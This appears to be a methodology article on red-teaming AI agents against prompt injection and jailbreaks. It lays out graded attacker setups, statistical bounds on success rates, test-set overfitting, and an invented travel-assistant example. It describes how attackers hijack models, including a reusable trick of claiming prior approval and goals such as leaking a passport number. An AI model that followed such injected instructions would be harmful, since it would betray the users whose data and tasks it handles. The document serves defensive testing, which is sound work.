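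1. Replay a saved collection of attacks, including every attack that worked on an earlier version of the system. A failure means the defence misses something already known, and the developer has the exact input to study.
2. Send the same attacks many times, or random variations of them, with nothing learned between attempts. If this succeeds where single attempts failed, the defence usually gives the right answer but not reliably.
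3. Let the attacker read the replies and revise its attack, then erase what it has learned when the episode ends. Extra failures suggest that the replies give away useful information, or that the target becomes easier to influence as a conversation goes on.
4. Let the attacker keep its notes from one episode to the next. Extra failures now mean that what works for one goal also works for others, so one discovery could do damage many times.
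5. Once the developers have finished changing the defence, retrain the attacker on it. A defence that fails only at this point was relying on the attacker's unfamiliarity with it.

In the last step, someone who understands the defence should choose the line of attack before a program starts searching. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences whose designers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks but had done so incompletely. Some of the successful strategies worked on several defences, but none would have broken all thirteen.

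Later steps don't always find more failures than earlier ones. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* describes Cisco's test of 15 commercial models. Against GPT-5.4, single prompts succeeded 2.7% of the time and conversations of several turns 24.7%. The pattern reversed for Amazon's Nova Micro, where single prompts succeeded 64.9% of the time and conversations 30.9%. A tester who skipped the single prompts would have missed most of Nova Micro's failures. Cisco suggests that a person should review any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 percentage points, as they did for eight of the 15.

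### Why the cheap steps stay

Fixed attacks take so little compute that a developer can rerun them after every change to the system. Their inputs stay the same, so if an attack that used to fail now succeeds repeatedly, the latest change is probably the cause. A learning attacker takes a different route on every run, so if it succeeds after an earlier failure, the defence may have got worse or the attack may have succeeded by chance.

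Fixed attacks also let testers compare models, but only while the test stays the same. The 2.0% that Schneier quotes for 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5 comes from Anthropic's July 2026 results on a prompt-injection benchmark by Gray Swan. In September, Anthropic gave 4.8% for the same model in its system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model) for Claude Fable 5.1. Between the two reports, Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks and begun testing with classifiers that pass some requests to an older model.

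The choice of attacks can also favour one model over another. Gray Swan takes its attacks from public contests, where contestants tailor them to the models being tested, so those models tend to do worse than models that weren't in the contest. Anthropic now leaves the contest models out of its comparison. A tester can keep one collection of attacks unchanged for comparing versions and add new attacks to another.

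A larger collection of attacks isn't necessarily a better one. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports that researchers hardened one copy of a small model against 7,132 attacks from PISmith and another against 4,282 from RL-Hammer. Attacks that neither copy had seen then hijacked the PISmith copy on up to 19 of 40 tasks and the RL-Hammer copy on up to 11. With only 40 tasks, this gap could be due to chance, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups. The researchers suspect that the attack programs kept rewording a few tricks, so they sort attacks by technique and reward the attack programs for finding new ones. A tester can also sort attacks by technique and report how many techniques worked along with the number of prompts.

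### The same attacker without its memory

To measure what memory adds, the tester runs two versions of the same attacker program with the same goals, judge, starting notes and query budget. One version keeps its notes throughout, while the tester resets the other's to the starting notes before each episode. If the first version consistently does better, memory across episodes is the reason. In a third version, the tester can restore the starting notes and hide the transcript after every query, which reduces the attack to repeated sampling.

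The wipe between episodes has to clear everything that could carry information forward for the memoryless adversary, such as notes, saved conversations, strategy databases, shared folders and updated weights. A simple check is to plant a made-up word in the notes during one episode and ask the adversary for it in the next, since the wipe has failed if the adversary can produce the word.

Wiping the notes also shortens the attacker's prompt, which alone may change how a language model behaves. The tester can check this by running another version of the attacker with notes of similar length from attacks on a different defence. If those notes help as much as the real ones, the attacker's memory of this particular defence adds little, and the benefit comes from general technique or a longer prompt.

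All versions of the attacker should attempt the goals in the same random orders, because the value of memory depends on what came earlier. The query budget should include the queries that the attacker uses to calibrate itself. The report should state the amount of training before the test separately, since it can be much larger than the budget. For example, Gray Swan's attack program, Shade, gets 200 attempts at each scenario in Anthropic's coding test, but it has already trained on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models.

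### Replaying what the attacker found

When an attack succeeds, the tester can replay the winning input, or the whole sequence of inputs, several times on a fresh copy of the system. If the replay nearly always works, the defence has a hole that other attackers could use without repeating the search, as a Go player did with the ring attack on KataGo. The tester can add the attack to the fixed collection. If the replay works only occasionally, the first success was partly luck. If it never works, the success may have depended on something that had built up in the original copy, such as a long conversation or a planted record. The judge may also have been wrong, so a person should read the original answer.

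### Resets, feedback and settings

A defence that stores past inputs also needs a stated reset rule. Resetting it after every query prevents it from recognising a repeated attack, but if it is never reset, it may learn the test itself, as SED did by learning from the requests that counted towards its score. Running the test once with the defence reset before each goal and once with its memory kept across goals shows how much it gains from that memory. The rule should also specify whether the attacker can open a new account after a ban.

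The tester should also specify what feedback the attacker gets, such as the full reply, the agent's actions, a detector's score or nothing at all. A sensible minimum is whatever a real attacker in that position could see. Giving the attacker more is a useful stress test, but the tester should report the result separately.

Settings can be hard to track even for professionals, but a log of which model answered each request, and with which settings, makes problems visible. In Anthropic's coding test, Shade succeeded in 9.26% of its attempts against Claude Fable 5.1, but a security classifier had sent 95% of the answered requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Shade never succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The 9.26% therefore mostly measures the older model, although it does describe what a user of the product would face. Gray Swan also discovered that some earlier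 runs labelled "without thinking" had used the models' reasoning mode.

### Success plotted against attempts

Developers and testers increasingly publish success rates at several attempt counts. The last column of the table shows what the success rate would have been if the attempts had been independent and every case equally hard.

| Target and test | One attempt | More attempts | If all cases were equally hard |
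|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five harmful tasks | 57% | 80% (25 attempts) | nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% (10), 63% (100) | 38%, 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 78.6% (200) | nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark, September 2026 | 0.4% | 3.6% (10), 4.8% (15) | 3.9%, 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, same benchmark | 0.1% | 0.7% (10), 1.0% (15) | 0.7%, 1.0% |

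The figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet come from *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) first published in January 2025. Those for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat. In the first three rows, the curve flattens well below the prediction, so some cases must have been much harder than others. The Fable 5.1 curve matches the prediction, but five successes in 7,124 runs are too few to show whether the cases differed in difficulty.

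For the September figures, Gray Swan used 1,804 saved attacks from its contests, so those curves describe a memoryless adversary. A tester could show the effect of memory by plotting the attacker's results with and without its notes on the same chart. If only the curve with notes keeps climbing, memory is helping the attacker reach goals that repetition alone has not reached within that budget.

The chart also needs a label showing whether it counts attempts or scenarios. With extra detectors switched on, Shade succeeded in 2.05% of its attempts against Fable 5.1 but in 18 of the 40 scenarios. In a browser test of earlier models, Anthropic gave its attacker 100 attempts per environment but reported the success rate of individual attacks, which was 1.4% for Opus 4.5 with the latest safeguards. The share of environments that the attacker eventually broke could have been much higher.

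Independent testers have also begun to publish such figures. In December 2026, Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker that it says it funds itself, unlike its private work for AI developers. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, prompt injections succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

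### How much a clean result shows

Suppose every attack fails. If the true success rate were p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent attempts would be (1 − p)^n. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 1,000 independent fixed prompts, the bound is 0.3%. It applies only to prompts from the same source as the 1,000.

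A July 2026 test by FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, shows how much the measured success rate depends on the source of the attacks. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes how the testers combined more than 60 published jailbreak techniques at random into 1,000 attacks on each model. They were looking for universal jailbreaks, which work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a whole category. None of the random combinations was a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, so the success rate for such combinations on that model is probably below 0.3%. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of the 1,000 (about 2%) were. When experts guided the choice of techniques, 231 of 500 attacks (46%) were universal jailbreaks for the same model.

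For an attacker that learns, the tester has to count runs, not queries, because each query in a run depends on the ones before it. The attacker may spend all of one run on a bad idea, while in another it might start with a good idea and succeed quickly. If 20 independent runs produce no success, the 95% upper bound on the attacker's success rate is 14%. If each run used 500 queries, treating all 10,000 queries as independent would give a bound of 0.03%, which is far too low. Lowering the bound to 5% takes 59 runs without a success, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300.

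If the attacker keeps its notes between goals, all the goals it attempts with those notes belong to one run, because an early discovery can affect every later goal. An attacker that attempts 100 goals this way produces one independent run.

The same care applies to repeated attempts at one scenario. In another browser test, Anthropic made ten attempts against Fable 5.1 in each of 110 environments, with its strongest safeguards on, and none succeeded. The upper bound on the success rate is 0.3% if all 1,100 attempts are treated as independent, but 2.7% if each environment counts as one case. Both bounds apply only to attacks like the ones tested, which came from earlier work against Claude Opus 4.7.

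Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty even when some attacks succeed. The 78.6% for Opus 4.6 equals 11 out of 14, and Anthropic's later computer-use test had 14 scenarios. If the earlier test was the same size, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 95%.

### How a test set wears out

Developers also carry information from one test to the next. If they change the defence after seeing each result, they are learning from the test set, and their scores can improve even when the defence doesn't. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, warn that this happens easily with a holdout set, the data an analyst keeps aside for testing.

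Suppose a developer has 1,000 test prompts, half of them attacks, and 501 candidate rules for spotting an attack. Each rule is no better than a coin toss. The developer scores every rule on the test set, reverses those that score below 50%, and combines all 501 by majority vote. On average, each rule now classifies about 51.3% of the test prompts correctly. The vote combines these small accidental advantages, so it classifies about 71% of the test prompts correctly, but it would get only 50% of new prompts right.

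With 95% confidence, all 501 separate scores were within about 7 percentage points of the truth. The combined filter's score was off by 21 points because the developer had used the 501 scores to build the filter.

For questions that the developer fixes in advance, a standard calculation gives the number of test cases, n, needed to answer k of them. If every answer has to be within τ of the truth, with a probability of at most β that any is not, then it is enough to have

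$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2k/\beta)}{2\tau^2}$$

Answering one question to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence takes 738 cases, and answering 1,000 questions takes only 2,120. So a developer who writes down 1,000 versions of a filter before testing any of them can test them all on the same 2,120 cases.

When each question depends on earlier answers, the guarantee needs many more test cases. According to *Generalization for Adaptively-chosen Estimators via Stable Median* (2017), the number of cases must grow in proportion to the number of questions, k, if the tester gives out raw averages or uses fresh data for each question. Adding a little random noise to each answer reduces the growth to the square root of k, because the developer learns the accidental details of the test set less precisely. For 1,000 questions, the number of cases grows by a factor of about 32 instead of 1,000, ignoring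 constants. *On Differential Privacy and Adaptive Data Analysis with Bounded Space* (2023) gives a matching lower bound for methods that run in a reasonable time, under a standard assumption from cryptography.

These results cover the worst possible sequence of questions, and ordinary developers probably overfit to a test set more slowly, but the results still support some simple habits. Developers can work freely with one collection of attacks while a separate team keeps a private one, tests on it rarely, records each use, and reports only rounded scores or a pass or fail. Once developers have seen which of the private attacks succeeded, the team should move those attacks to the open collection and write new ones.

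### Separate tasks for practice and testing

An attacker can also overfit. Shade practises on the same 40 coding scenarios that Anthropic uses to score it. Anthropic calls this a deliberately permissive test, since real attackers usually don't know the details of their target system, and repeated attempts make them easier to catch. The result measures how often Shade can break those scenarios, but it may overstate how well Shade would do in new ones.

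CAISI avoided this problem when it tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had done well against older attacks. It used AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and travel tasks created by researchers at ETH Zurich. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on a random subset of the office tasks and tested them on the rest. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the best new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, so the attackers hadn't just learned the details of their practice tasks.

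That comparison changed the attacks but didn't isolate the effect of the attackers' memory, and CAISI doesn't report how many queries the attackers used. The comparison does show how far a fixed benchmark can fall behind new attacks. CAISI recommends adapting each evaluation to the system under test, trying attacks several times, and reporting results for each harmful task as well as the average. Its 57% average covered tasks as different as sending a harmless email to a stranger, running a malicious program, and stealing a user's files.

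CAISI has published its extended version of AgentDojo, which testers can also run through Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*. Official guidance is less developed. MeriTalk reported in early 2026 that CAISI was still asking companies how they measured the security of AI agents so that it could develop guidelines.

### Cost, reproducibility and weak attackers

Much of a full suite can be cheap to run. FAR.AI estimates that its search cost about $58 for each universal jailbreak it found on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. On Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent more than $14,200 without finding one. The cost per success is a useful result, but it applies only to that search method. Developers can run the first two steps after every change, the memory tests before each release, and the retrained attacker only on the version they intend to ship.

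Learning attacks are harder to reproduce than fixed ones, especially if they rely on a commercial model that its developer later changes or withdraws. An open-weight attacking model avoids that problem. The tester should also save the attacker's code, starting notes and complete transcripts, so that other researchers can replay the attacks it found and check the judge's decisions even if they can't repeat the search. The range of results across several runs is also more reproducible than the best result.

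A more serious objection is that a learning attacker may be too weak for its results to be informative. In Anthropic's coding results, after Gray Swan trained the Shade attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, the attacker's success rate per attempt rose from 0.3% to 19.47% against Claude Sonnet 5 and from 2.68% to 90.93% against Opus 5, both in reasoning mode. Against Fable 5.1, it rose from 9.26% to 56.87%. Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 under the old attacker but less safe under the new one.

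Testers can check whether an attacker is strong enough by first running it on a system with no defence and on a defence that other researchers have already broken. If it fails there, its failure against another defence is very little evidence that the defence is robust. Testers can also use several attackers from different teams.

A test suite needs more than an attacker that the defence has trained against. OpenAI trains a model called GPT-Red to find prompt injections while other models learn to resist it. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios outside its training set, so it is a capable attacker. Its direct prompt injections succeeded in only 0.05% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had used GPT-Red's attacks to train that model. The low rate may show that GPT-5.6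 Sol has learned to resist GPT-Red's particular attacks, much as each new KataGo learned to beat the previous adversary. Retraining GPT-Red against the finished model would be a better test.

### A small suite with invented numbers

Suppose a company wants to test a travel-booking assistant. The numbers in this example are invented. The testers choose 20 goals, such as getting the assistant to forward a passport number, and allow 50 queries per goal. One campaign covers all 20 goals in random order, so it uses up to 1,000 queries. The testers replay 1,000 saved attacks for the first step and run ten campaigns for each of the middle three. The table shows the average number of goals reached.

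| Adversary | Original defence | Patched defence |
|---|---|---|
| Saved attacks | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sampling | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Learning attacker, memory wiped after each goal | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Same attacker, memory kept | 9.0 | 5.0 |
| Attackers retrained on the patched defence | not run | 10.8 |

On the original defence, keeping the memory added four goals on average, but the gain came from four of the ten campaigns. Those four reached 14 to 16 goals, while the other six reached 4 to 6, about the same as with the memory wiped. In all four, the attacker had found the same trick worth remembering, which was to claim that a travel agency had already approved the change.

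If the testers treated all 200 goals in each version as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of memory would be 2.2 to 5.8 goals. Treating each campaign as one unit widens the interval to roughly 0 to 8. The testers would need more campaigns to estimate the average effect well, but they can already see from the transcripts how the memory helped.

The developers replay the trick on fresh copies of the assistant, and it works for 13 of the 20 goals with no further learning. They add it to the saved attacks and patch the defence. No saved attack works any more, but the 0.3% bound for 1,000 clean prompts doesn't apply here, because the developers already knew those attacks when they wrote the patch. The memory test is more informative. Letting the attacker keep its notes now barely helps it, so it is no longer finding a trick that it can reuse.

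Finally, the testers train five new attackers against the patched defence, with 40,000 queries each on separate practice goals. These attackers reach 3, 4, 12, 17 and 18 of the test goals, an average of 10.8. To check whether the extra training alone explains this, the testers train five more attackers for just as long against the original defence. This second group reaches an average of 6.2 test goals against the patched defence. The difference of 4.6 goals suggests that training against the patched defence helped, but with five attackers in each group it could be due to chance.

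At one cent per query, replaying the saved attacks costs $10, the 30 campaigns on each version cost up to $300, and training the five attackers on the patched defence costs $2,000. The company should report the best result, 18 goals, as well as the average, because someone who trains five attackers will use the best one.
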